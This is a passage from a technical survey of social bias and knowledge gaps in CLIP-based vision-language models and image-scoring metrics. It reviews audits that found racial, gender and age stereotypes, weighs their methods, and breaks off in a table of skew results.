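# Bias and knowledge gaps about underrepresented groups in vision-language models and in the metrics built on them

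## How vision-language models work and how they are used to score images

Vision-language models are machine-learning models trained on images and text together. Some calculate how well a picture and a sentence match, and others answer questions about a picture. Developers train them on hundreds of millions of images and captions from the web, where some people, places and practices appear often, while others rarely appear or are described mainly by outsiders. A group is underrepresented when its share of that material is much smaller than its share of the world's population. A model trained on this material may describe members of such a group in stereotypes or fail to recognise the things around them.

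Researchers and companies also use these models to score captions, compare image generators, decide which web images to keep as training data, and optimize generators for higher scores. Several studies have found that such scores are biased.

### How CLIP learns to match images and captions

Many of the scores are based on CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained it on 400 million image-text pairs from public web sources. They searched for pairs whose text contained one of 500,000 terms and took at most 20,000 pairs per term. The core of the list was every word that occurs at least 100 times in English Wikipedia. A garment that English Wikipedia seldom mentions was therefore unlikely to have its own search term, though searches for other terms could still find pictures of it.

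CLIP has two encoders, one for images and one for text. Training repeats the same few steps over and over:

1. The image encoder turns each picture in a batch into an embedding, a vector of several hundred numbers. The text encoder does the same with each caption.
2. The program compares every image with every caption. A batch of N pairs gives N × N combinations, of which N are true pairs. Radford and colleagues used batches of 32,768, which makes more than a billion combinations.
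3. A contrastive loss treats each image as a multiple-choice question with all the captions in the batch as options, and each caption as a question with all the images as options. The loss is low when the true partner gets most of the probability.
4. The training algorithm adjusts both encoders slightly to lower the loss, then takes the next batch.

The comparison in step 2 uses cosine similarity, which measures the angle between two vectors and ignores their length:

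cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

For the vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3), multiplying entry by entry and adding gives 12 + 12 = 24. Both vectors have length 5, so their cosine is 24/(5 × 5) = 0.96. Two vectors that point the same way have a cosine of 1, and two at right angles have a cosine of 0.

The loss depends only on which caption appeared with which image, not on whether the caption is accurate or fair. If web pages regularly pair certain words with certain faces, an encoder that learns this association will match captions to images better and get a lower loss.

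CLIP can classify images without task-specific training, which is usually called zero-shot classification. To sort photographs into dogs and cats, a user writes "A photo of a dog." and "A photo of a cat.", embeds both sentences and the photograph, and picks the label whose sentence has the higher cosine similarity to the photograph. On ImageNet, a standard test of object recognition, the best CLIP model reached 76.2% accuracy this way without using any of the test's 1.28 million labelled training images. Adding "A photo of a" to the bare label raised accuracy by 1.3 points.

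A softmax converts the cosines into probabilities that add up to 100% across all the labels. Even if a person or object fits none of the labels, one of them still gets the highest probability. Its probability can also be much higher than the others when its cosine is only slightly larger, because CLIP first multiplies the cosines by a learned factor, which Radford and colleagues capped at 100. At that cap, two labels with cosines of 0.30 and 0.25 get probabilities of 99.3% and 0.7%.

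### How a model answers questions about an image

CLIP can compare but cannot write. Generative vision-language models add a language model, and the recipe in *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023), which introduced the model LLaVA, is still a good guide to how they work. It took CLIP's image encoder and trained a small projection that converts image features into vectors of the same size as the language model's word embeddings. The language model then receives the picture as though it were a run of extra words, together with the question, and produces an answer word by word. In symbols, with x for the image and q for the question:

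probability of an answer = f(P(E(x)), q)

E is the image encoder, P the projector and f the language model.

The language model in a vision-language system can be far larger than the vision encoder. In *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales*, Lee, O'Neill and colleagues (2026) joined a vision encoder of about 400 million parameters to a language model of 743 billion, and trained only a 50-million-parameter projector between them. They tested the system on the same questions with and without the images. On MMMU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice test about pictures, it got 56.8% right with the images and 42.3% without them, while guessing would give 12.2%. On the art questions of a related test, it did slightly better without the images, 63.3% against 56.7%. A correct answer is therefore weak evidence that the model recognised what the picture shows. The model may have relied on what is usual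 in its training text, which fails most often when the picture shows something unusual in that text.

The language model probably cannot make up for what the encoder misses. Lee and colleagues found that in their system, the features arriving from the projector already separated an object from its background, and the language model's 78 layers added very little to that separation. Their language model was frozen, whereas most developers now train the encoder and language model together, so the finding may not fully carry over to those models. Encoders have changed less than language models. According to *Unified Pix Token And Word Token Generative Language Model* (2026), recent open models such as Kimi 2.5 and Qwen2.5-VL build on SigLIP, a CLIP-type model from Google that uses a different loss. Versions of its successor, SigLIP2, rank highest among the encoders compared in *A Strong Baseline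 for Evaluating Vision Encoders in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026).

### Scores built on these models

*Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that there are so many different scores for generated images because an image, unlike a solution to a mathematics problem, has no correct answer to check it against. Human ratings are the obvious standard, but they are expensive and hard to reproduce.

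**CLIPScore** is the simplest substitute. Older caption metrics compared a machine's caption with captions that people had written for the same image. Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues (2021), in *CLIPScore*, dropped the human captions and used CLIP directly:

CLIPScore = 2.5 × max(cos(c, v), 0)

Here c is the embedding of the caption and v that of the image. The factor 2.5 only rescales the scores to lie between 0 and 1, since Hessel and colleagues saw cosines between roughly 0 and 0.4. On a set of 17,000 expert ratings of captions, CLIPScore had a rank correlation of 51.2 (out of 100) with the experts. SPICE, an established metric that used four or five human captions per image, reached 44.9. CLIPScore did worse than the older metrics on news captions, which require knowledge of the people and events in the picture.

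**VQAScore** puts a question to a generative model instead. Lin, Pathak and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Text-to-Visual Generation with Image-to-Text Generation*, define it as

VQAScore = P("Yes" | image, "Does this figure show '{text}'? Please answer yes or no.")

Lin and colleagues criticized CLIP for treating a sentence as a bag of words, so that it barely distinguishes "the horse is eating the grass" from "the grass is eating the horse". On Winoground, a test of matching two captions to the right two images, CLIPScore matched everything correctly in 7.8% of cases, compared with 16.7% for chance and 85.5% for people. VQAScore did far better, although the model that Lin and colleagues built for it still uses a CLIP encoder to process the image.

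**Feature distances** rate a whole set of images at once. The best known is the Fréchet Inception Distance, or FID, from *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule* (2017). An image-recognition network converts real and generated images into features, and FID compares the mean m and covariance C of the two collections:

FID = |m₁ − m₂|² + Tr(C₁ + C₂ − 2(C₁C₂)^½)

A lower FID is better. FID uses a network trained on ImageNet labels, without captions, so it is related to the other scores but not built on CLIP. The result depends on the real images chosen for comparison. If those mostly show European kitchens, a generator that makes faithful images of Ghanaian kitchens gets a worse FID because its images differ more from the comparison set.

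**Aesthetic predictors** estimate how attractive an image is. The predictor from LAION, a non-profit that publishes large collections of web images, computes a weighted sum of the numbers in the CLIP image embedding v, plus a constant b: score = w · v + b. It does not use the prompt.

**Reward models** learn from people's choices. A common training rule, which *Multimodal LLMs as Customized Reward Models for Text-to-Image Generation* (2025) applies, is the Bradley-Terry model:

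P(people prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If a reward model scores image A one point above image B, it predicts that 73% of people would choose A. Training adjusts the rewards until such predictions fit the recorded choices, so the rewards depend on whose choices were recorded. *Bias at the End of the Score* (Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues, 2026) traces the data behind three widely used reward models. PickScore learned from anonymous users of a web app who picked the image they liked better, while ImageReward and HPS learned from paid or recruited annotators who ranked images. How well an image matches its prompt and how much it appeals to a viewer are different qualities, and *TerraVis* (2026) treats the two kinds of score as complementary.

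**Model judges** are general vision-language models asked in ordinary language to rate an image or choose between two. They outperform the other scoring methods on current tests. In *AutoRubric-T2I* (2026), Google's Gemini-3-Flash scored 70.8 on a benchmark for image rewards when comparing images in pairs, while CLIPScore scored 52.6.

All these scores serve for evaluation, meaning the comparison of models or systems. FID mostly stops there, since it cannot rate a single image. The others can also act on images one at a time. In filtering, a score decides what enters a training set: OpenAI's CLIP models filtered the two billion image-text pairs of LAION-2B, as *Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text* (2023) points out, and that collection then trained new CLIP models. In selection, a generator makes several images for one prompt and the user sees only the one with the highest score. In optimisation,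 the score steers the generator. Developers either retrain it to earn higher rewards, or leave it unchanged and adjust the random noise from which it starts each picture, as *CARINOX* (2025) does. Abdel Magid and colleagues write the second method as

best noise = the ε that maximises R(G(ε, p), p)

with G for the generator, p for the prompt and R for the reward. A small preference in R that would barely show in an average can grow here, because the search keeps moving in whichever direction R rises.

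### Bias and knowledge gaps

A score can be unfair to a group in two ways that call for different repairs. Suppose a model recognises doctors perfectly well but gives the caption "a doctor" a higher score when the doctor is a man. That is bias, a systematic difference between groups that the task does not justify. Suppose instead that it has hardly ever seen injera, the spongy flatbread of Ethiopia and Eritrea, and takes it for a pancake. That is a knowledge gap. With invented cosines, the two might look like this:

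| Image | Caption | Caption correct? | Cosine | CLIPScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Male doctor | "a doctor" | yes | 0.32 | 0.80 |
| Female doctor | "a doctor" | yes | 0.28 | 0.70 |
| Spaghetti | "a plate of spaghetti" | yes | 0.32 | 0.80 |
| Injera | "a plate of injera" | yes | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Injera | "a pancake on a tray" | no | 0.24 | 0.60 |

A captioning program that identifies every doctor correctly would score 0.80 on the men and 0.70 on the women. A filter that keeps pairs with a cosine of at least 0.30 would keep the man's photograph but discard the woman's. The injera rows are worse in one respect: the wrong caption scores higher than the right one, so a developer who trusted the score would prefer the program that makes the mistake.

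Training on more captioned pictures of injera should narrow a model's knowledge gap about the dish, but adding pictures of doctors may not remove a bias about who doctors are, and may strengthen it if the new captions repeat the old pattern. Researchers test for bias with counterfactual image sets, in which they try to change only the person and keep the rest of the picture fixed. They test for a knowledge gap by giving the model a right and a wrong description of a picture and checking which one it scores higher. The two problems overlap in practice, because a model with little information about a group may rely on the few stereotyped captions in its training data.

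In *Survey of Social Bias in Vision-Language Models*, Lee, Bang and colleagues (2023) distinguish intrinsic bias, which is in the embeddings, from extrinsic bias, which is unequal performance on a task. They report a dispute over whether intrinsic bias is worth correcting, since it does not always lead to extrinsic bias. This dispute is largely irrelevant to CLIPScore, which measures the similarity of two embeddings, so a skew in the embeddings directly skews the score.

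### Limits of the group labels

To compare groups, researchers need a label for each person in a picture, but they can almost never ask the person. Studies therefore use perceived race and perceived gender, which an annotator or a classifier infers from appearance.

People disagree about race labels for images more than the categories suggest. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues, 2025) used classifiers to label about 200 million people in a collection of 400 million web images. The classifiers labelled the race of more than half of them "unclear". About 28% of all the people detected were labelled White, some four times as many as the next largest group, Black. Two human annotators then checked 648 images. The classifier agreed with the humans on race about as well as they agreed with each other, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.638 compared with 0.654 (1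 is perfect agreement, 0 is chance).

Datasets that use the same names for racial categories also apply them differently. In *One Label, One Billion Faces*, Khan and Fu (2021) took four collections of faces labelled Black, White, East Asian and South Asian, trained a classifier on each, and tested it on the other three. Accuracy fell by 5% to 20%. The four classifiers agreed most on faces labelled Black (average kappa 0.78) and least on those labelled White (0.615) and South Asian (0.645). Khan and Fu suspected that the high agreement reflected a narrow stereotype, so they tested the classifiers on faces from particular ethnic groups. Agreement was 0.89 for Gambians but 0.58 for Ethiopians, and 0.94 for Icelanders but 0.49 for Sardinians. The samples were small, with 27 to 49 faces each, but the differences are large. The four categories also leave out indigenous Americans and people of mixed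 descent.

Some researchers use skin tone instead of perceived race. Skin tone is easier to define, but Lee and colleagues note in their survey of social bias that the six-step Fitzpatrick scale, which doctors developed to predict how skin reacts to ultraviolet light, works less well for darker skin. The ten-step Monk scale covers the range of skin tones more evenly. Perceived race is better suited to studying stereotypes than to making claims about who the people in the pictures are, because people treat others according to the race they appear to be, and a model's stereotypes also attach to appearance.

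Gender labels are even cruder. Most studies allow only two, and *GenderBias-VL* (2024) states that its labels may not match anyone's identity. Giving the classifier a third option does not help much. In *A Large Scale Analysis of Gender Biases in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2025), a model with "nonbinary" among its choices gave that label to 332 of 5,675,715 people, too few to analyse. This count cannot be used to estimate how many nonbinary people the images show, because appearance does not reveal whether someone is nonbinary. Girrbach and colleagues recommend that future collections let people identify themselves where possible.

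Researchers usually use language or country as a proxy for culture. *CultureMINE* (2026), a survey of work on the cultural abilities of language systems, found that 72.8% of papers used language as the main proxy, 22.2% used country or region, and 5% used something else. *Hire Your Anthropologist!* (2025) argues that national labels hide ethnic, linguistic and religious differences, and cites one benchmark that puts Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand under a single heading. Sorting images by country can hide these differences too. If a model scores 0.85 on images from a majority group, which make up 90% of a country's sample, and 0.35 on the remaining 10%, its national average is 0.80.

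## What CLIP associates with different groups of people

Most audits of CLIP's social associations rely on portraits, which show little besides a face. If CLIP matches portraits of one group to the word "criminal" more often than portraits of another, nothing in the pictures justifies the difference.

### Labels for crime and animals

Agarwal, Krueger and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating CLIP*, published an early audit, most of them from inside OpenAI. They took 10,000 pictures from FairFace, a collection of face photographs with similar numbers from seven racial groups, and had CLIP choose one of 21 labels for each picture. Fourteen labels named a race and a gender. The researchers added four non-human labels ("animal", "gorilla", "chimpanzee" and "orangutan") and three about crime ("thief", "criminal" and "suspicious person"). CLIP gave a crime label to 16.5% of the men and 9.8% of the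 women. The rates by race were:

| FairFace race label | Crime label | Non-human label |
|---|---|---|
| White | 24.9% | 5.5% |
| Indian | 24.4% | 7.6% |
| Middle Eastern | 19.7% | 2.0% |
| Black | 16.4% | 14.4% |
| Latino | 10.8% | 3.7% |
| Southeast Asian | 4.4% | 1.9% |
| East Asian | 1.3% | 0.0% |

CLIP gave Black faces non-human labels almost twice as often as it did the group with the next-highest rate. White faces have the highest rate in the crime column, which is harder to interpret. CLIP always picks one of the 21 labels, so it may pick a crime label because that label fits well or because the race labels fit badly. Hamidieh, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Implicit Social Biases in Vision-Language Models*, note that CLIP linked White faces to the label "white" more weakly than it linked other faces to their own race labels. That may explain part of the high crime rate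 for White faces in the table.

The list of labels mattered even more for children. CLIP gave a crime or non-human label to 35.0% of children aged 3 to 9 and 29.5% of those aged 10 to 19, but none of the labels described a child. When the researchers added "child", the rates fell to 4.3% and 14.7%, according to the version of the table that Radford and colleagues printed. No adult age group's rate fell by more than 1.3 points. The new label did not change any embedding, so a child's portrait was exactly as similar to "criminal" as before, but "child" now usually scored highest. Better labels can therefore prevent some of the harm when CLIP is used as a classifier, but they would not affect CLIPScore, which compares a picture with a single caption.

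Counting only the most probable label can also hide associations. When Agarwal and colleagues ran CLIP on photographs of members of Congress, the most probable labels for both men and women included "lawmaker" and "legislator". When they lowered the probability threshold for counting a label from 4% to 0.5%, "nanny" and "housekeeper" appeared for women, and "prisoner" and "mobster" for men.

*The Bias of Harmful Label Associations in Vision-Language Models* (Hazirbas, Sun et al., 2024) repeated the non-human test on faces from 26,358 videos whose participants had stated their own age and gender. The models ranked the 1,000 ImageNet labels plus "people" and "face". A result counted as harmful if most of the top five labels were apes, monkeys, "pig" or "cockroach". This happened for 72.9% of the people with the darkest skin and 21.6% of those with lighter skin. The absolute rates mean little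 because the list held 18 kinds of ape and monkey but only two words for humans, so a result could count as harmful even if "people" and "face" ranked highest and three monkey labels followed. The gap between groups is more informative, since the same rule applied to everyone. BLIP-2, a newer model, had lower rates but a larger ratio between the groups, 44.5% to 6.7%. The direction of the gender gap varied by model. One CLIP model gave harmful labels to cisgender women about twice as often as to cisgender men, while BLIP-2 gave them more often to men.

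Photographs of different groups may also differ in other ways, such as expression and lighting. *Social perception of faces in a vision-language model* (Hausladen, Knott and colleagues, 2024) separates these influences by changing one attribute at a time in synthetic faces. Age, gender and race each changed how closely CLIP matched a face to words for social judgments, and Black women received the most extreme values. The bias is therefore unlikely to come only from the choice of photographs. But facial expression had a larger effect than age, and lighting had about as large an effect as age. If the people in one group's photographs smile less, auditors could mistake an effect of expression for an effect of race.

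### So-B-IT: 374 words and the faces closest to them

Hamidieh and colleagues avoided the problem of competing labels by searching for faces with one caption at a time. Their list, So-B-IT, contains 374 words covering ten types of bias, including crime, occupation, religion and behaviour. They put each word into a caption such as "a photo of a terrorist", ranked the FairFace pictures by their similarity to it, and looked at the top 100. If a word had no link to race, each of the seven racial groups would supply about 14 of the 100 faces. For "terrorist", CLIP retrieved mostly Middle Eastern men. They also tested a version of OpenCLIP, an open reproduction of CLIP, that was trained on LAION-2B. More than half of the faces it retrieved for "homemaker" were of Indian women.

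They also calculated a score that uses all the faces, not only the top 100. For a caption c and a group G:

association(c, G) = (mean similarity of c to faces in G − mean similarity of c to all other faces) / standard deviation of the similarity over all faces

For "terrorist" and Middle Eastern faces, OpenCLIP's score was 1.05, so the average Middle Eastern face was about one standard deviation closer to the caption than the average of the rest. If the similarities follow a bell curve with the same spread in every group, a random Middle Eastern face would score higher than a random other face nearly four times in five. The top of the ranking would be far more lopsided, because a modest shift in the average matters most at the extremes. If the group made up a seventh of 100,000 pictures, it would fill nearly 90 of the top 100 places. A search engine that displays only the best matches would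 therefore show a much stronger stereotype than the average similarity suggests.

Other scores were much lower. Among the crime words, the closest to Black faces was "felon" (0.37), to White faces "psychopath" (0.32) and to Latino faces "gang-related" (0.20). One of the 28 words has to score highest for each group, so a score of 0.20 is weak evidence of a stereotype. OpenCLIP also retrieved few Black or Latino faces for almost all of the behaviour words, so a photo search for "confident person" or "friendly person" might hardly ever show people from these groups.

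Hamidieh and colleagues also tested a version of CLIP adjusted by other researchers to reduce gender bias. It had the least gender bias of the four models they compared, but the most racial bias. In the original CLIP, the words "ambitious" and "rich" were closest to East Asian faces. In the adjusted model, their association with White faces was much stronger. "Terrorist" was even closer to Middle Eastern men than before and less close to Middle Eastern women. They conclude that correcting bias on one attribute can worsen it on another. However, the original CLIP they tested was the ViT-B/32 version, while the adjusted model started from ViT-B/16, which cuts pictures into smaller patches, so some of the difference may come from the encoder and not from the correction.

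Gender bias was strongest for occupations. The training captions are a likely source, since 69% of the LAION captions that contained "nurse" and a gendered pronoun had a female pronoun. *Surgeons Are Indian Males and Speech Therapists Are White Females* (2025), a later audit, tested four CLIP and OpenCLIP models on prompts such as "Photo of a dentist" and found the associations described in its title.

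### The embedding association test

The So-B-IT score is a variant of the embedding association test, which researchers first developed for word embeddings. *Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings* (2018) gives the original formula. It needs two sets of target words, for example S = {math, algebra, …} and T = {poetry, literature, …}, and two sets of attribute words, such as A = {man, he, …} and B = {woman, she, …}. Each target word w gets a score for how much closer it is to A than to B:

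g(w) = mean of cos(w, a) over A − mean of cos(w, b) over B

effect size = (mean of g over S − mean of g over T) / standard deviation of g over S and T together

A shorter version tests a single item, such as one photograph:

d(w) = (mean of cos(w, a) over A − mean of cos(w, b) over B) / standard deviation of cos(w, x) over all x in A and B

Take a portrait with these invented similarities:

| Word | Set | Cosine with the portrait |
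|---|---|---|
| kind | A, pleasant | 0.24 |
| honest | A, pleasant | 0.22 |
| cruel | B, unpleasant | 0.20 |
| rude | B, unpleasant | 0.18 |

The means are 0.23 and 0.19, and the standard deviation of the four cosines is 0.0258. So d = (0.23 − 0.19) / 0.0258 = 1.55, a strong association with pleasant words. A test of a whole group averages such values over many portraits and compares the average with those of other groups.

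Dividing by the standard deviation makes the effect size d a measure of how cleanly the two sets separate, not how far apart they are. If the four cosines were 0.213, 0.211, 0.209 and 0.207, the differences would be ten times smaller but d would still be 1.55. CLIPScore does depend on the distance, so the average gap between pleasant and unpleasant captions would fall from 0.10 points to 0.01.

*Semantic Properties of cosine based bias scores for word embeddings* (2024) proves that the test can also miss a bias. If "cruel" in the example had a cosine of 0.28, both sets would average 0.23 and d would be zero, even though the portrait would be closer to "cruel" than to any other word. *Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations* (2019) shows that with only one target word on each side, the original test gives its maximum effect of 2 in one direction or the other, whatever the words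 are. Long word lists reduce this problem.

Another objection is that researchers use the test for a purpose it wasn't designed for. Its inventors wanted to show that embeddings reproduce the results of the Implicit Association Test, a psychological test of people's associations. According to *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias* (2020), other researchers later began using the embedding test, without good grounds, to predict how biased a system would be in practice. The paper found no correlation between the two for word embeddings.

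### Errors on ordinary photographs

An experiment on CLIP's internal workings has linked its associations to its errors more directly. In *Locating Demographic Bias at the Attention-Head Level in CLIP's Vision Encoder*, Yasser, Phunjanna and colleagues (2026) had a CLIP model trained on LAION-2B sort 25,416 photographs into 42 professions. The model labelled 78.2% of the female doctors as nurses, compared with 39.4% of the male doctors. Its vision encoder has 384 attention heads, small units that combine information from different parts of a picture. The researchers then searched for heads whose output resembled words for gender, and switched off four of them by replacing each head's output with its average over all the pictures.

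The share of female doctors labelled as nurses fell to 55.3%, and the share labelled correctly rose from 13.4% to 29.6%. The results for male doctors hardly changed. Switching off four random heads from the same layers had no effect on the overall gender disparity, which suggests that the chosen heads carried information about gender that influenced the choice of profession. But across the professions that showed a gender bias, the disparity fell by only 5%, and accuracy on actual nurses dropped by 5.4 points. The method did not reduce age bias. Yasser and colleagues also used the same photographs to set the thresholds for choosing heads and to measure the effect, so the improvement may be somewhat overstated.

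Gender also affects how well models recognise the objects around a person. *Vision-Language Models Performing Zero-Shot Tasks Exhibit Disparities Between Gender Groups* (Hall, Gustafson and colleagues, 2023) tested CLIP and two models that build on it: Detic, which draws boxes around objects, and LSeg, which labels every pixel. Using 25,215 photographs, it compared how accurately each model recognised 408 kinds of object in pictures of men and of women. The models recognised neckties, for example, more accurately in pictures of men. Average accuracy over all objects differed little by gender, because gaps in favour of men and of women cancelled out. For Detic and LSeg, how well confidence matched accuracy also differed by gender.

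Many of the gaps were in the same direction as the gender associations in word2vec, a model of word meanings trained only on news text. Hall and colleagues take this as a sign that language contributes to the bias. They also checked the result on a second photo collection. The gap exceeded five points in the same direction in both collections for 20 objects with CLIP and 15 with Detic.

Some of these gaps in accuracy come from the labels or the photographs rather than the models. Some of the items labeled "necktie" in the first collection were halter swimsuits, which tie at the neck and which women wear more often. A model that correctly did not call one a necktie was marked wrong. Hair also tends to be longer and easier to see in pictures of women.

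### Whether bias in the embeddings carries over

Ghate, Charlesworth and colleagues (2025), in *Biases Propagate in Encoder-based Vision-Language Models*, tested whether the association test predicts what a model retrieves. They studied two sizes of CLIP and BLIP-2, and six groups: Asian, Black and White men and women. The portraits came from 597 people who had stated their own race and gender, and the researchers blended faces within each group to get 1,000 images per group. One of their experiments went like this:

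1. For each portrait, they calculated d using the 25 most positive and the 25 most negative words from a list of 20,000 that people had rated.
2. They retrieved the 500 sentences closest to the portrait, such as "This is the word happy.", and averaged the ratings of the words in them.
3. They calculated the rank correlation between the two numbers over the 1,000 portraits of a group. A value of 1 would mean that the portraits came in the same order on both.

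Other experiments searched for images with text or measured links to groups instead of positive and negative words. The average correlation over 114 analyses was 0.83 (standard deviation 0.10). Of these, 42 were baselines that checked, for instance, whether pleasant pictures retrieve pleasant words. The 72 analyses that tested bias averaged 0.82. In the association test itself, Black women and Black men were closest to negative words (standardised scores of −1.43 and −1.31), White people scored about 0.45, and Asian women were closest to positive words (1.21).

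One objection is that a high correlation is almost guaranteed by how the two measures are calculated. The association test averages the cosine similarity between a portrait and certain words, and retrieval ranks words by the same similarities, so a portrait close to negative words will retrieve negative words. Ghate and colleagues reply that the link is not trivial, because its strength varied between groups. Both points seem right, but the variation shows only that the test predicts retrieval less well in some cases.

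Ghate and colleagues also report a stronger link in larger, better models and a weaker one for underrepresented groups. On portraits of White women, the correlation was 0.78 in the smaller CLIP and 0.88 in the larger, but two sizes of one model are little evidence for a general rule. The results for underrepresented groups are mixed. In one experiment with BLIP-2, the correlation was 0.51 for Asian men and 0.53 for Black men, against 0.86 for White women. In a baseline that retrieved images by group, it was 0.86 for Black women and 0.53 for White women. They suggest that captions often mention when a woman is Black but call a White woman simply "a woman", so the model learns a less distinct idea of "White women". A weak correlation means that the association test is a poorer guide to what the model will retrieve for a group, not that the group gets fairer treatment.

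*From Global to Local* (Ramos, Hirota and colleagues, 2025) found that an audit on one kind of photograph is a poor guide to a CLIP model's bias on another. Using 4,614 web photographs of people, it measured how much better each of 29 CLIP models was at finding the right caption for one group than for another, then repeated the measurement on clusters of similar pictures. The model with the fourth-lowest gender bias overall had the highest gender bias on pictures with guitars. The ranking of the models clearly resembled the overall ranking only for watermarked pictures (a correlation of 0.59 for gender). For sports pictures, the correlation was −0.01. A cluster could contain as few as about 100 pictures, so part of this disagreement may be chance.

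For the main experiment, Ramos and colleagues picked ten of the models with similar accuracy but different levels of bias. They connected each to the same frozen language model through a small projector, trained all ten projectors on the same data, and measured the finished systems' bias in answering questions and writing captions. None of the 28 correlations between a CLIP model's bias and the bias of the system built on it was statistically significant. The strongest was 0.61, with a p-value of 0.06. Ten models are too few to rule out a moderate link, since a rank correlation over ten points must reach about 0.65 to be significant.

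Their explanation is that training made the ten systems alike because the projectors had to produce vectors that the same language model could use. The average similarity between the models' embedding spaces rose from 0.940 to 0.994 during training. From this they conclude that the original CLIP model's bias is largely irrelevant to the finished system. That goes too far, because if all ten CLIP models had learned the same stereotype and passed it on, comparing the systems would not reveal it.

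The two studies differ in almost every part of the design:

| | Ghate and colleagues | Ramos and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Each point in a correlation is | one image or text | one of ten models |
| Between the CLIP embedding and the result | nothing | a trained projector and a language model |
| Result measured | what the model retrieves | answers and captions |
| Measure of bias in CLIP | association test | gaps in caption retrieval and skewed face searches |
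| Correlation | 0.83 on average | 0.61 at most, none significant |

Both results can be true. Within one unchanged model, the portraits closest to negative words retrieve more negative words, but choosing a CLIP model with less measured bias may not make a captioning program fairer once a developer has trained new parts on top of it. CLIPScore and CLIP-based data filters resemble the retrieval experiments because they use CLIP's cosine similarities directly. Model judges are closer to the systems that Ramos and colleagues built, and an audit of the CLIP encoder alone cannot show how biased the judges' answers will be.

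## Whether more data and larger models reduce the bias

More data and larger models could plausibly reduce bias, because a larger collection of web images contains more pictures of every group, and larger models make fewer errors on most tests. Berg and colleagues compared nine CLIP models in 2022 and found less gender bias in those trained on more data.

More data should narrow knowledge gaps, as with injera, but it may leave a bias in place. If 70% of the captions about nurses describe a woman in both a small collection and a large one, the extra data only gives the model a more precise estimate of the same skew. *Dataset Scale and Societal Consistency Mediate Facial Impression Bias in Vision-Language AI* (Wolfe, Dangol and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar pattern in first impressions of faces, such as whether someone looks trustworthy. The more data a CLIP model was trained on, the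 more closely the structure of its impressions resembled that of human biases.

### 131 CLIP models compared

The broadest comparison is *Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance* (Ghate, Slaughter and colleagues, 2025), which covers 131 CLIP models with 102 million to 5 billion parameters, trained on 26 datasets of 12 million to 5 billion image-text pairs. The researchers gave each model 26 embedding association tests, which measure whether one group is closer than another to pleasant words or images. They then used a regression to estimate how the effect size depended on the dataset, dataset size, model size and architecture.

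Only the choice of dataset had a significant effect. The baseline was models trained on Conceptual 12M, a small dataset whose makers replaced people's names with a generic word for a person. The effect size was 0.33 higher for models trained on LAION data, 0.35 higher for those trained on OpenAI's data and 0.61 higher for those trained on DFN, a dataset that a neural network had filtered for quality.

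However, some of the tests don't concern people. They compare flowers with insects, or musical instruments with weapons, and a model scores higher if it places flowers closer to pleasant words. These tests produced the largest effects, so part of DFN's 0.61 may come from associations that nobody would want to remove.

The same problem affects the link Ghate and colleagues report between bias and performance on 35 image tasks. The correlations for flowers and instruments were high, from 0.44 to 0.82. For race, the only significant correlation they report (0.35) came when both the people and the pleasant things were images, where better models placed White Americans somewhat closer than Black Americans to pleasant images. For gender, better models placed men closer than women to pleasant words. Most tests on race and age showed no clear relationship. Better performance therefore did not reliably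 come with less social bias, but there is little evidence here that it makes social bias worse.

The finding that dataset size had no significant effect contradicts Berg and colleagues, but it is weak evidence. Conceptual 12M and several of the other collections each exist in only one size, so the regression can hardly separate the effect of their size from that of their content.

### LAION at 400 million and at two billion pairs

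A more direct test compares models of the same design trained on smaller and larger datasets from the same source. *The Dark Side of Dataset Scaling* (Birhane, Dehdashtian and colleagues, 2024) reports such a test of 14 OpenCLIP models trained on either LAION-400M or LAION-2B. The test images were portraits of 597 people with self-reported race and gender, all with neutral expressions and the same grey T-shirt. Each model chose among eight labels: "human being", "animal", three kinds of ape, "thief", "criminal" and "suspicious person".

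In the two smaller designs, the share of portraits labelled "criminal" fell by 33 percentage points on average with the larger collection. In the largest design, ViT-L/14, it rose by 37.5 points. The breakdown for ViT-L/14 shows where the increase came from:

| Group | "Criminal", 400M | "Criminal", 2B | Change in "suspicious person" (points) | Change in "human being" (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
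| Black men | 12.4% | 77.4% | −65 | +1 |
| Latino men | 1.9% | 71.2% | −75 | +6 |
| White men | 8.1% | 61.3% | −52 | −2 |
| Asian men | 0.0% | 28.8% | −79 | +50 |
| Black women | 21.2% | 41.3% | −5 | −15 |
| Latina women | 3.6% | 39.3% | +5 | −41 |
| White women | 2.2% | 23.3% | +34 | −56 |
| Asian women | 0.0% | 7.0% | −18 | +11 |

Birhane and colleagues emphasise the rise for Black and Latino men, but almost all of it came from portraits that the model trained on the smaller collection had labelled "suspicious person". The share of these men's portraits labelled "human being" hardly changed, and that share fell most for White and Latina women. Whether more data made the model worse, and for whom, therefore depends on which label one counts.

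Birhane and colleagues acknowledge that a different choice of labels or wording could reverse their results. They also could not control the batch size or the number of training epochs. The two collections differ in more than size because LAION lowered the minimum similarity score for including a pair from 0.30 to 0.28. *On Hate Scaling Laws For Data-Swamps* (Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues, 2023), an earlier audit by some of the same researchers, compared the captions. According to the Mozilla Foundation, where Birhane was a fellow, the rate of hateful and stereotyping content was nearly 12% higher in the larger collection.

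Al Sahili, Patras and Purver (2025), in *Data Matters Most*, added OpenAI's own training data to the comparison. They used two encoder sizes and two sets of photographs: FairFace portraits and PATA, which shows people in settings such as offices and sports grounds. Their measure of unequal treatment, skew, is the relative gap between two groups:

skew = (higher rate − lower rate) / lower rate

If a model gives a crime label to 12% of one group and 8% of another, the skew is (12 − 8)/8 = 0.5. For race, they averaged over all pairs of groups. The skews for crime labels were:

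| Training data | Encoder | Gender, FairFace | Gender, PATA | Race, FairFace | Race, PATA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 400M | small | 1.19 | 1.09 | 1.81 | 3.59 |
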